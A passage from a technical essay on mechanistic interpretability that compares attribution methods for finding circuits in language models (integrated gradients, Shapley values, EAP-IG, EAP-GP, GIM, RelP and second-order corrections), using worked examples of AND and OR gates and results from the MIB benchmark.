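Integrating over $t$ from 0 to 1 turns the weight on each set of size $s$ into $s!\,(n-1-s)!/n!$. This is the probability that, in a random order, those $s$ players come before player $i$ and the rest come after. So integrated gradients, applied to the multilinear extension, gives the Shapley value. The derivative is $t$ for the AND gate and $1-t$ for the OR gate, and both integrate to ½.

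The formula also connects measurements from earlier sections. At $t = 1$ the derivative is the component's drop under noising, and at $t = 0$ it is the recovery under denoising. Kramár and colleagues corrupt random subsets, including each component with probability $p$, which measures the derivative at $t = 1-p$ with the sign reversed. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) describes the Shapley value in the same terms, as the expected gain averaged over all joining probabilities. An input masked at one end of this range can still get credit from the rest of it.

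A real network is not its own multilinear extension, though. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) prove that integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree for every pair of starting and final values only if the function is the sum of a multilinear function and separate functions of each variable. The ReLU gates do not have this form. Integrated gradients matched the Shapley value for them above because their two inputs were interchangeable.

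### Unequal inputs

The agreement ends when the inputs differ in size. In these examples, all the corrupted values are 0, and each pair gives the result for $a$, then $b$.

| Function | Clean $a$, $b$ | Integrated gradients | Shapley value | Drop under exact noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, a+b)$ | 2, 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| $\min(a, b)$ | 1, 3 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| $\max(a, b)$ | 1, 0.9 | 1, 0 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.1, 0 |

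The first row is the ReLU OR gate. Since $a+b=3t$, the gate saturates a third of the way along the path, when $a$ has contributed ⅔ and $b$ has contributed ⅓. Either input alone would have been enough, but the split reflects only how fast each one was rising before the gate saturated.

The second row, an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, is more worrying for circuit discovery. The function $\min(a,b)$ has the truth table of an AND gate, and its output falls to 0 if either input does. But $a$ is the smaller input all along the path, so the gradient with respect to $b$ is always 0, and integrated gradients misses $b$, which exact noising would find. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either their answer or the Shapley value seems somewhat subjective. That is reasonable when the goal is to divide up credit, but a researcher looking for the parts a behaviour needs has a clear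 reason to include $b$.

The scores in the third row add up to the whole change of 1, so they are complete. But a circuit made from the components with nonzero scores contains only $a$, and it is far from complete because $b$ keeps the output at 0.9 after $a$ is removed. ReLUs can build both functions, for example $\max(a,b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$.

The Shapley value avoids these problems but takes much more computation. An exact calculation requires the payoff of every subset of components, and even a single random order requires one run per component. Some mixtures of clean and corrupted values may also be unlike anything in the model's training. Integrated gradients has a similar weakness when its path runs between token embeddings.

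### Too few steps

In practice a sum replaces the integral, and the sum can miss a short stretch of gradient completely. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. Hanna and colleagues use five in EAP-IG, at $t$ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, where 1 is the clean run. If the inputs of a ReLU gate go from 0 to 1 together, the results are:

| Gate | Part of the path with a gradient | Exact score, each input | Score from five steps |
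|---|---|---|---|
| AND, 2 inputs | last half | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| OR, 2 inputs | first half | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| AND, 10 inputs | last tenth | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| OR, 10 inputs | first tenth | 0.1 | 0 |

The steps include the clean end of the path but not the corrupted end, so they give too much credit to AND gates and too little to OR gates. An OR gate also gets too little credit when both inputs are strong. If $a$ and $b$ are both 10 on the clean run, then $\min(1,a+b)$ saturates after 5% of the path. The exact score is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 for each input, but all five steps land in the flat region and give 0. With 100 steps, the score is still only about 0.4, because only four steps land where the gradient is 1.

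Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in the output, and using more steps if they don't. That check would catch this failure, since the scores sum to 0 while the output changes by 1.

Hanna and colleagues tested between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks. Two steps gave unfaithful circuits for Greater-Than, but from three steps on, the circuits were about equally faithful. Hanna and colleagues suggest that an accurate integral may not matter much for finding circuits, and that a clean and a corrupted prompt are probably closer together than an image and the all-black image often used as its baseline.

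### Do the scores need to add up?

A commenter on Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post defending integrated gradients as a decent attribution method, objected to completeness, the requirement that scores add up. The commenter doubted that anyone should care about the derivative at the baseline (the starting point of the path), and thought there was no sensible way to get completeness, either in neural networks or when assigning credit for decisions. The post's author replied tentatively that scores with no bound or normalisation hardly seem to be attributions.

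Other arguments for completeness concern how to interpret the scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives meaning to a score's size and sign. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) says that it lets each score be read as a share of the change in the output.

The objection has some force for gates. Removing either input of an AND gate lowers the output by 1, so the two effects add up to 2. This sum is reasonable because the behaviour needs both inputs. Scores of ½ for each input add up to 1, but patching a single input never changes the output by ½. Someone who wants to predict the result of patching one input should therefore use the effect of that patch.

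Completeness is more useful in a search. If moving a set of components together changes the output, at least one of them must have a nonzero exact score. Single-patch scores can all be zero in that case, as the OR gate shows. But completeness doesn't guarantee a nonzero score for every component that matters, as $b$ shows in the last two rows of the table of unequal inputs.

The case for the straight line is weaker than the case for completeness. Every path between the two runs gives complete scores if the method multiplies each gradient by the component's movement along that path. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but averaging over several paths, as the Shapley value does, also meets their requirements. Apollo Research argues for the straight line because a hidden layer has no preferred coordinates,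 and scores should behave sensibly when the coordinates are rotated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that such uniqueness proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

### Paths through a transformer

In a transformer, which masked inputs get credit depends on what the method interpolates. EAP-IG on inputs, proposed by Hanna and colleagues, interpolates between the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts and lets the model recompute everything else. It averages the gradient at each connection over the interpolated points, then multiplies that average by the difference between the upstream component's clean and corrupted outputs. Because activations change throughout the network, two redundant inputs can both get credit even if they are in different layers.

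But the activations don't move in straight lines, because they depend on the embeddings through all the earlier layers. If both inputs of a gate follow $t^2$ instead of $t$, they reach ½ at $t = 0.71$, and each input scores 0.71 for an OR gate and 0.29 for an AND gate. These scores sum to 1.41 and 0.59, although the output changes by 1 in both cases. EAP-IG's scores for internal connections are therefore not always complete, and the difference between the two gates comes from the earlier layers, not from the gates themselves.

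EAP-IG on activations follows the method that Marks and colleagues used for sparse-autoencoder features. It keeps the clean prompt and interpolates the activations directly, one layer at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula as if only one node moved, which would make it equal to the exact single patch. But the method needs only a few passes per layer, which is possible only if all the nodes in the layer move together.

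When integrated gradients varies one layer at a time, the scores for an OR gate's two active inputs depend on which layers they are in. If both are in the same layer, they rise together and split the attribution. If one is in layer 3 and the other in layer 5, with no connection between them, each stays on while the other varies, so both score zero.

| Method | What moves | Two active inputs of a ReLU OR gate, same layer | Different layers |
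|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Exact single patch | one component | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG on activations | one layer at a time | share the credit | 0 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | embeddings, and so everything after them | share the credit | share the credit |

(The table assumes enough steps and inputs that rise at the same speed.)

EAP-GP, which Zhang and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025, replaces the straight line with a path that depends on the model. The path starts at the clean activations, and each step moves a fixed distance in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output on the corrupted run. Because the step length doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, the path can leave a nearly flat region quickly.

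EAP-GP can't leave a region that is completely flat. When both inputs of the ReLU OR gate are on, the gradient is exactly zero, so EAP-GP has no direction to follow. A smooth gate has a small gradient even when it is saturated, so the method can work there. Like EAP-IG, EAP-GP multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the two end points, so a path steered toward steep regions can also make scores too large.

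### How faithful are the circuits?

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG on inputs, and exact patching of one connection at a time on six tasks in GPT-2 small. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on the corrupted prompt.

- On IOI, exact patching quickly passed 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at about 0.6.
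- On gender bias in pronouns, exact patching was slightly ahead for circuits of up to 500 connections, but all three methods passed 0.8.
- On Greater-Than, EAP-IG was ahead of EAP by about 0.1 for small circuits, and on naming a capital's country by at least 0.2 at every size.
- On hypernymy (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems"), EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness by 2,000 connections. EAP was only halfway there, and neither circuit based on exact patches did as well as EAP-IG.

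On subject–verb agreement, EAP-IG also found the connection into the first MLP layer, which EAP missed. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, it did better than EAP wherever the two differed noticeably.

If EAP-IG only reduced linearisation error, exact patching should score connections at least as well. We would expect the hypernymy result if EAP-IG also credits masked inputs, but Hanna and colleagues warn that EAP-IG may have performed well there by leaving out heads that hurt the model's performance.

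The scores also suggest that EAP-IG is more than a better approximation to single patches. Its correlation with exact effects was above 0.8 on every task and always higher than EAP's. But its total error was not consistently lower, and EAP's ranking of all the connections was closer to the exact ranking. EAP-IG's ranking was closer only for roughly the top 50 connections, which probably matter most for a small circuit. Averaging just the gradients of the two runs did as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement.

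Zhang and colleagues report larger gains from their adaptive path. With 97.5% of GPT-2 small's connections removed, the results were:

| Method | Faithfulness, IOI | Faithfulness, Greater-Than | Time, IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

EAP-GP has a large advantage over EAP-IG on IOI, but tasks that were already easy left little room for improvement. On gender bias, for example, EAP-GP scored 92.7% and EAP-IG 90.8%. Using more than five steps sometimes made EAP-GP worse, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to the path oscillating near the corrupted activations.

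### Standing on the MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test for circuit discovery methods. The test covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. It measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes, rather than for a single circuit, and summarizes the results in two numbers. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the average faithfulness over all sizes, so higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) is the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best.

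EAP-IG on inputs had the best average among the original baselines. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, later compared those baselines with new entries on private test data. The CPR scores for IOI were:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of connections | 2.30 | 1.21 | – | – |
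| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 3.20 | 2.08 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | – | – |
| Bootstrapped selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 3.01 | 2.39 |

The hybrid ensemble and bootstrapped selection both build on integrated gradients. The ensemble averages the scores of EAP, both kinds of EAP-IG, and a learned mask that starts from EAP-IG's scores. Bootstrapped selection keeps the connections whose EAP-IG scores have the same sign across resampled sets of prompts. More recently, Arora and colleagues found that RelP, which changes the backward pass instead of the path, was the best attribution method on MIB. In their own experiments, RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients.

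A CPR above 1 means that the circuits outperform the full model, usually because they omit components that work against the right answer. CMD, where lower is better, penalises this, and the gap between EAP and EAP-IG is much smaller on it. For IOI in Qwen, EAP scores 0.15 and EAP-IG scores 0.02, but the two methods tie in GPT-2 small and Llama. On the harder science questions in Llama, EAP is slightly better, at 0.18 against 0.22.

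Neither number measures whether a circuit is complete, so a method can do well on both while finding only one input of each OR gate. MIB's closest test uses a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to use a known IOI circuit. The score is the probability that a connection in the circuit outranks one outside it. EAP-IG on activations scored 0.81, EAP 0.73 and EAP-IG on inputs 0.71. Exact patching scored only 0.28, perhaps because it ran on fewer examples or because it measures each connection independently. But a method that learns a mask over all the connections at once scored 0.74, about the same as EAP, so considering connections together gave no great advantage.

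### How much do the results change with the prompts?

The circuits also depend heavily on which prompts a researcher uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that in GPT-2 small, even the exact effect of a connection varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often about half the mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

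They then ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.561 with resampling, 0.790 when they generated new datasets, and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is at least 0.8.

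Different versions of the method can disagree even more. For IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the EAP-IG circuit on activations had an overlap of only 0.125 with the median circuit across seven configurations. This low overlap is not surprising, because the circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and their outputs differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts.

Circuits with low overlap can also work the same way. If an OR gate has two interchangeable inputs, a small change in the prompts can change which one is included in the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using prompts with common or rare tokens. The circuits had different connections, but the connections specific to one group of tokens also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core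 shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

They used ACDC, so we can't conclude from their result that EAP-IG's instability is equally harmless. Méloux and colleagues found that the resampled circuits disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts on average, which interchangeable inputs alone wouldn't explain.

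## Can a modified backward pass restore the credit?

A backward pass multiplies slopes together from the output back to each component, so a single slope of zero removes all the credit that would pass through it. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging slopes over several passes. Another option, which takes less compute, is to run one backward pass and replace each misleading slope with a different number.

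### Slopes between two runs

Shrikumar and colleagues did this in 2017 with DeepLIFT, a method for explaining predictions in terms of input features. DeepLIFT compares each input with a reference input, which can be the corrupted prompt. At a nonlinear function with one input $x$ and output $y$, its Rescale rule replaces the derivative with $\Delta y/\Delta x$, where $\Delta$ is the change from the reference run to the clean run. Linear steps keep their weights, and the chain rule combines these ratios and weights as usual.

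When both inputs to the OR gate $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$ are off in the reference run and on in the clean run, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ReLU's gradient on the clean run is 0, but its Rescale slope is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = ½. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, and each input changes by 1, so each gets (−1) × ½ × (−1) × 1 = ½ of the credit. For the AND gate, the ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so each input again gets ½.

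Integrated gradients also gave each input half the credit. It must agree with the Rescale rule when a gate is one nonlinear function of a weighted sum, because the average slope along the straight path is then exactly $\Delta y/\Delta x$. Both methods therefore restore the credit without showing whether the gate is AND or OR.

It also shares the problem with $\min(a,b)$, which a network can compute as $a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$. If $a$ goes from 0 to 1 and $b$ from 0 to 3, the ReLU's input goes from 0 to −2 while its output stays at 0. The slope is 0, so $b$ gets nothing and $a$ gets everything. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, for such cases. It separates the positive push on the ReLU (+1, from $a$) from the negative push (−3, from $b$) and averages the effect of adding each one first and second:

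- The positive push raises the ReLU's output by 1 if it comes first. If it comes second, the ReLU's input only goes from −3 to −2, so nothing changes. The average is ½.
- The negative push changes nothing if it comes first. If it comes second, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −2 and the output falls by 1. The average is −½.

The network subtracts the ReLU's output from $a$, so $a$ gets 1 − ½ = ½ and $b$ gets ½. These are the Shapley values. But RevealCancel computes Shapley values only for two groups, the positive and the negative contributions to the ReLU's input. It still splits each group's credit in proportion to the size of the contributions. For $\min(1,a+b)$ with $a=2$ and $b=1$, it gives ⅔ and ⅓, as integrated gradients does.

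Shrikumar and colleagues also tested a network that had learned an AND. They trained it on simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters, and one of its three tasks was to detect whether a sequence contained binding sites for both the proteins GATA1 and TAL1. In sequences with both sites, integrated gradients, the Rescale rule and ordinary gradients multiplied by the input change occasionally gave a strong TAL1 site a score of zero or less. RevealCancel corrected this when used on the last, fully connected layer. Using it on every layer made the scores noisier.

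Transformers contain operations that DeepLIFT's original rules don't cover, such as the query-key product and the softmax inside each attention head.

### The softmax as an OR gate

Edin, Christensen and colleagues designed the method in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* for transformers. They analyse the OR gate that appears when the softmax moves weight between positions that hold the same information, which they call attention self-repair.

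Let $s_j$ be the attention score of position $j$, $w_j$ its weight after the softmax, and $v_j$ the value that the head copies from it. If the head's output $o=\sum_j w_jv_j$ is the metric, then

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = w_j\sum_{k\neq j} w_k\,(v_j-v_k).$$

Raising one attention score takes weight from every other position, but this changes the output only where the other position holds a different value. Suppose the attention scores are (5, 5, 0) and the values are (1, 1, 0). The weights are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.0034, and the output is 0.997. The first two positions have equal values, so moving weight between them doesn't change the output. Only the third position contributes to the derivative of the output with respect to the first score, and it has almost no weight, so the derivative is 0.498 × 0.0034 = 0.0017.

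GIM (gradient interaction modifications), the method in the paper, leaves the forward pass alone but flattens the softmax during the backward pass. It divides the attention scores by a temperature $T=2$ before computing the derivative. As *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) writes out the rule, the backward pass differentiates $\mathrm{softmax}(s/T)$, which gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\,w_j^{(T)}\sum_{k\neq j} w_k^{(T)}(v_j-v_k).$$

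The flattened weights are 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039, so the derivative is ½ × 0.480 × 0.039 = 0.0095, nearly six times the ordinary one. (Code that used the flattened weights but left out the factor $1/T$ would get 0.019.)

Now suppose both high attention scores are −5 on the corrupted run:

| Change in the head's output | One attention score patched | Both patched |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.003 | −0.983 |
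| Estimate from the ordinary gradient | −0.017 | −0.033 |
| Estimate with temperature 2 | −0.095 | −0.189 |

The flattened softmax recovers about a fifth of the joint effect. Recovering all of it would take a derivative of 0.049, but in this example no temperature gives more than 0.014. The derivative also shrinks quickly as attention gets sharper. With attention scores of (20, 20, 0), it is only 0.000006 at temperature 2.

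Flattening also reduces ordinary saturation. In the earlier example, changing one key lowers an attention weight by 0.878. The ordinary gradient predicted a drop of 0.020, while the gradient computed at temperature 2 predicts 0.181. Unlike the query-key correction in AtP*, GIM changes the slope at every softmax in the backward pass, including those many layers after the component.

### GIM's other two changes

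The second change is to treat LayerNorm's scaling factor as a constant. Normally, when a component's contribution shrinks, LayerNorm scales up everything that remains, and this compensation lowers the component's gradient. The change fixes the earlier example in which the residual stream goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the metric is the first coordinate after rescaling. Both ordinary derivatives are zero at (1, 0). With the scale held at its clean value, the derivative for the first coordinate is 1 and the estimate is −1, which is correct. But if a patch only lengthened the stream to (2, 0), the estimate would be 1 even though the rescaled coordinate would not change.

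The third change, gradient normalisation, halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities. Edin and colleagues give an example in which a query is $4X$ and a key is $5X$, with $X=3$. Their product is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting $X$ to 0 reduces it by 180. The gradient estimate adds the effect through the query to the effect through the key, which gives a drop of 360, and halving it gives the correct 180. But if a component feeds only the query, removing it still reduces the product by 180, while the halved estimate is 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by two is too coarse in such cases.

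GIM halves the gradient at the product of attention weights and values, at the product of queries and keys, and inside gated MLP layers. In the softmax example, credit that reaches a query passes through the first two of these and is halved twice, so it ends up only 1.4 times as large as with ordinary gradients.

### Which change does the work?

GIM takes about as much compute as plain attribution patching. Edin and colleagues used it to score connections in all four models on the MIB benchmark's public test set. Its average CPR, where higher is better, was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG on inputs and 0.93 for EAP. On CMD, where lower is better and the signs of the connection scores don't matter, GIM and EAP-IG tied at 0.07, and EAP got 0.08. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's lead on CPR could come from distinguishing helpful connections from harmful ones. If so, the lead isn't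 evidence that GIM finds more masked inputs.

They tested the softmax rule more directly by looking for attention self-repair among the most influential 1% of attention weights. They counted a case when at least two positions each had a weight above 0.01 and had nearly the same effect per unit of weight. Every input contained such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In Llama-3.2 1B, on a fact-checking dataset, ablating the two largest attention scores together usually did more damage than the sum of the separate effects, and the flattened softmax estimated the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did. These cases were selected because they fit the description of an OR gate, so the test covers only cases where the rule should work.

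Edin and colleagues also removed each change in turn. To save compute, they did this on a related problem, scoring input tokens instead of connections. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output falls as they remove the highest-scoring tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how much it falls as they remove the lowest-scoring tokens, so lower is better. Averaged over five models and six datasets, the results are:

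| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the flattened softmax | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without the frozen LayerNorm scale | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without gradient normalisation | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The flattened softmax, the only change aimed at OR gates in attention, makes the smallest difference by far. Most of GIM's advantage on this problem comes from better handling of LayerNorm and products. The proportions could differ for circuits.

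When Edin and colleagues scored one layer at a time in three models, GIM clearly beat EAP, EAP-IG and the softmax part of AtP* in early layers, but EAP-IG was slightly ahead in middle and late layers.

### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining predictions. That method passes the output's value backwards and divides it among the inputs of each layer, using rules designed to keep the total constant. Relevance patching (RelP) uses the resulting coefficients in place of gradients and multiplies them by the difference between the corrupted and clean activations. It needs no more passes than attribution patching.

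Like GIM, RelP holds LayerNorm's scale constant and halves the gradient in gated MLP layers, but it handles the activation function differently. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU equal to $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. RelP treats $\Phi(x)$ as a constant, so the slope becomes $\Phi(x)$, which is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point instead of the slope of the tangent.

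GELU versions of the two gates show what this does. They are $\mathrm{GELU}(a+b-1)$ for AND and $1-\mathrm{GELU}(1-a-b)$ for OR, with inputs of 0 or 1 as before:

| Gate | Direction | Ordinary gradient, each input | RelP, each input | Exact single patch | Joint patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | noising | −1.08 | −0.84 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| AND | denoising | −0.08 | +0.16 | +0.16 | +1.00 |
| OR | noising | +0.08 | −0.16 | −0.16 | −1.00 |
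| OR | denoising | +1.08 | +0.84 | +0.84 | +1.00 |

RelP corrects the sign in the two masked cases and matches the exact effect of a single patch in all four. The match is partly a coincidence, because each of these patches moves the GELU's input to 0, where RelP's line meets the curve. If one input feeds the OR gate alone and falls from 2 to 0, the exact change is −1.00, but RelP estimates −0.32 and the gradient +0.17.

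RelP still misses most of the joint effects, since its two scores for the noised OR gate add up to only −0.32. With sharper gates, it misses practically all of them, because its slope is only about 0.0000003 when the GELU input is −5 instead of −1. For a ReLU, RelP's slope is the ordinary gradient, so both inputs of the saturated ReLU OR gate still score zero. They also score zero with GIM, which doesn't modify activation functions.

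DeepLIFT gives these inputs ½ because its slopes depend on both runs. GIM and RelP compute their slopes from the clean run alone, so these can't reflect how far the patch will move a saturated unit. RelP also does nothing about attention self-repair. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't use relevance propagation's rule for attention, which holds the attention weights constant and so blocks all credit to queries and keys.

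They compared RelP with exact patches on 100 pairs of IOI prompts with the names swapped. The table gives correlations with the exact effects for five of their eight models, with plain attribution patching first and RelP second:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
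| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

The largest gains are for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable. In GPT-2 small, RelP fixes the estimate for the first MLP layer in particular. Both methods do much worse in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. As in the tests of AtP*, the exact values come from single patches, so these correlations measure only how well RelP removes linearisation error.

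RelP was also about as good as integrated gradients with ten steps at finding feature circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 300 examples to find the circuits and 100 others to test them. RelP's neuron circuits were somewhat more faithful than those found with integrated gradients.

### Is GIM less accurate than plain attribution patching?

Zhang and Wang tested GIM as an estimator of single-patch effects and found it significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. They took the five attention heads with the largest exact effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of exact effects. They also measured how many of those five heads each method placed in its own top five. Four of their results, again with attribution patching first and GIM second, are:

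| Model and task | Error on the top five heads | Top five heads found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1%, 54.7% | 87.6%, 74.8% |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1%, 41.4% | 69.5%, 67.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7%, 77.7% | 47.3%, 29.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8%, 30.6% | 77.6%, 67.6% |

GIM is meant to estimate the effect of changing several interacting components together, so the effect of a single patch is the wrong standard for its main aim. In the softmax example, patching one attention score has an exact effect of −0.003. The ordinary estimate is five times too large and GIM's is 28 times too large, but GIM's is much closer to the joint effect. A method that gave masked inputs the credit they deserve would necessarily do badly on a test where the correct answer for those inputs is zero.

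Giving credit to masked inputs can't explain GIM's errors on the five heads with the largest single-patch effects, though, because those heads are not masked. Gradient normalisation is a more likely cause, since it halves the credit on some paths and not on others. Shrinking every score equally would have kept the heads in the same order, but GIM also found fewer of the right heads.

Zhang and Wang's other results are more favourable to GIM. On 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the median error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. On factual completion in Gemma-2-2B, they averaged each head's scores over prompts before ranking the heads, and GIM and attribution patching both had a rank correlation of 0.719 with the exact effects. This is hard to reconcile with GIM finding so many fewer of the top heads on the same task, even though that measure ranks the heads for each prompt before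 averaging.

It is also unclear which version of GIM they tested. They say they followed the public code, but describe the change as removing the self-repair term from the softmax gradient. Taken literally, that would remove the effect of weight moving to other positions, and the derivative in the softmax example would be 0.25 instead of 0.0095. They don't mention the changes to LayerNorm and products.

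The comparison is still a good reason not to use GIM to predict single patches, or to draw up a shortlist that a researcher will check with single patches. Zhang and Wang attribute the disagreement to GIM's focus on connections instead of components, and say their result doesn't invalidate GIM for its intended use. But exact patching of one connection at a time also misses redundant connections, so the more important difference is between individual and joint effects. Edin and colleagues say that the right choice depends on the causal question, and that GIM is based on the naive assumption that a patch will change all the interacting attention scores. A fair test of GIM would patch redundant heads together and check whether GIM's scores predict the damage better than ordinary gradients do. Edin and colleagues did this for pairs of attention scores, but neither paper did it for whole heads.

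## Do second derivatives or a few exact measurements help?

Attribution patching keeps the first term of a Taylor expansion and drops the rest. Zhang and Wang put the next term back. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's activation, taken at the unpatched run. Then

$$I(n) = \hat I(n) + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta + \text{remainder},$$

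and the corrected estimate is the sum of the first two terms. Where attribution patching extends a straight line from the clean activation to the corrupted one, the correction extends a parabola. For small patches, the error then shrinks with the cube of the patch size instead of the square.

One attention head's output at one position in GPT-2 small has 64 numbers, so the Hessian with respect to that output has 4,096 entries. A Hessian-vector product avoids computing them all. The researcher runs a backward pass to get the gradient, takes its dot product with $\delta$, then differentiates the result in a second backward pass to get $H\delta$. Taking the dot product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$ gives the term in the formula.

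When we noise one input of the smooth AND gate with both inputs on, the slope is 0.066 and the second derivative is −0.656, so the second-order correction adds ½ × (−1)² × (−0.656) = −0.328. This moves the estimate from −0.066 to −0.394, but the exact effect is −0.987. The corrected estimate still falls short because it uses the curvature at the clean run, where the gate has hardly begun to switch off.

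The multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal steps and computes a new slope and curvature at the start of each. For a smooth enough metric, the error bound shrinks as $1/K^2$. Five steps bring the estimate for the AND gate to −0.994. Two steps give −1.37, which is too large in magnitude because the second step starts at the gate's steepest point.

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to flag doubtful estimates. Their reliability score is

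$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat I(n)|},$$

the size of the correction relative to the original estimate, so a high score means an unreliable estimate. The AND gate's input scores 4.9, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad.

### Results for attention heads

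The table uses the error measure from their test of GIM, which covers the five heads with the largest exact effects. The last column shows integrated gradients with only one head varied at a time.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | – |
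| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |

A single correction more than doubled the error for Pythia-410M on IOI. Zhang and Wang explain that the patches there are so large that the parabola overshoots, and that three or more steps fix this.

Integrated gradients along one head's own path should converge to the exact effect as the number of steps increases, but for Pythia-410M on IOI the error was 18.47% with 35 steps, no better than with ten. Something other than curvature, such as a difference between the path and the patch used for comparison, probably causes much of the remaining error.

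The correction made little difference for neurons patched after their nonlinear function, where the error was already small. For neurons patched before it, the correction removed 56% to 67% of the error. A correction that used only the curvature of the neuron's own function gave an error above 750%, which was worse than no correction. This supports Zhang and Wang's argument that most of the error arises downstream.

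Better estimates also improved circuits. In five of six settings on the MIB benchmark, the five-step version had a higher CPR and a lower CMD than both EAP and EAP-IG on inputs. For GPT-2 on IOI, its CPR was 2.24, close to the 2.30 that exact patching reached on the private test data. We would expect this from a good approximation to single patches.

### Head L4H11

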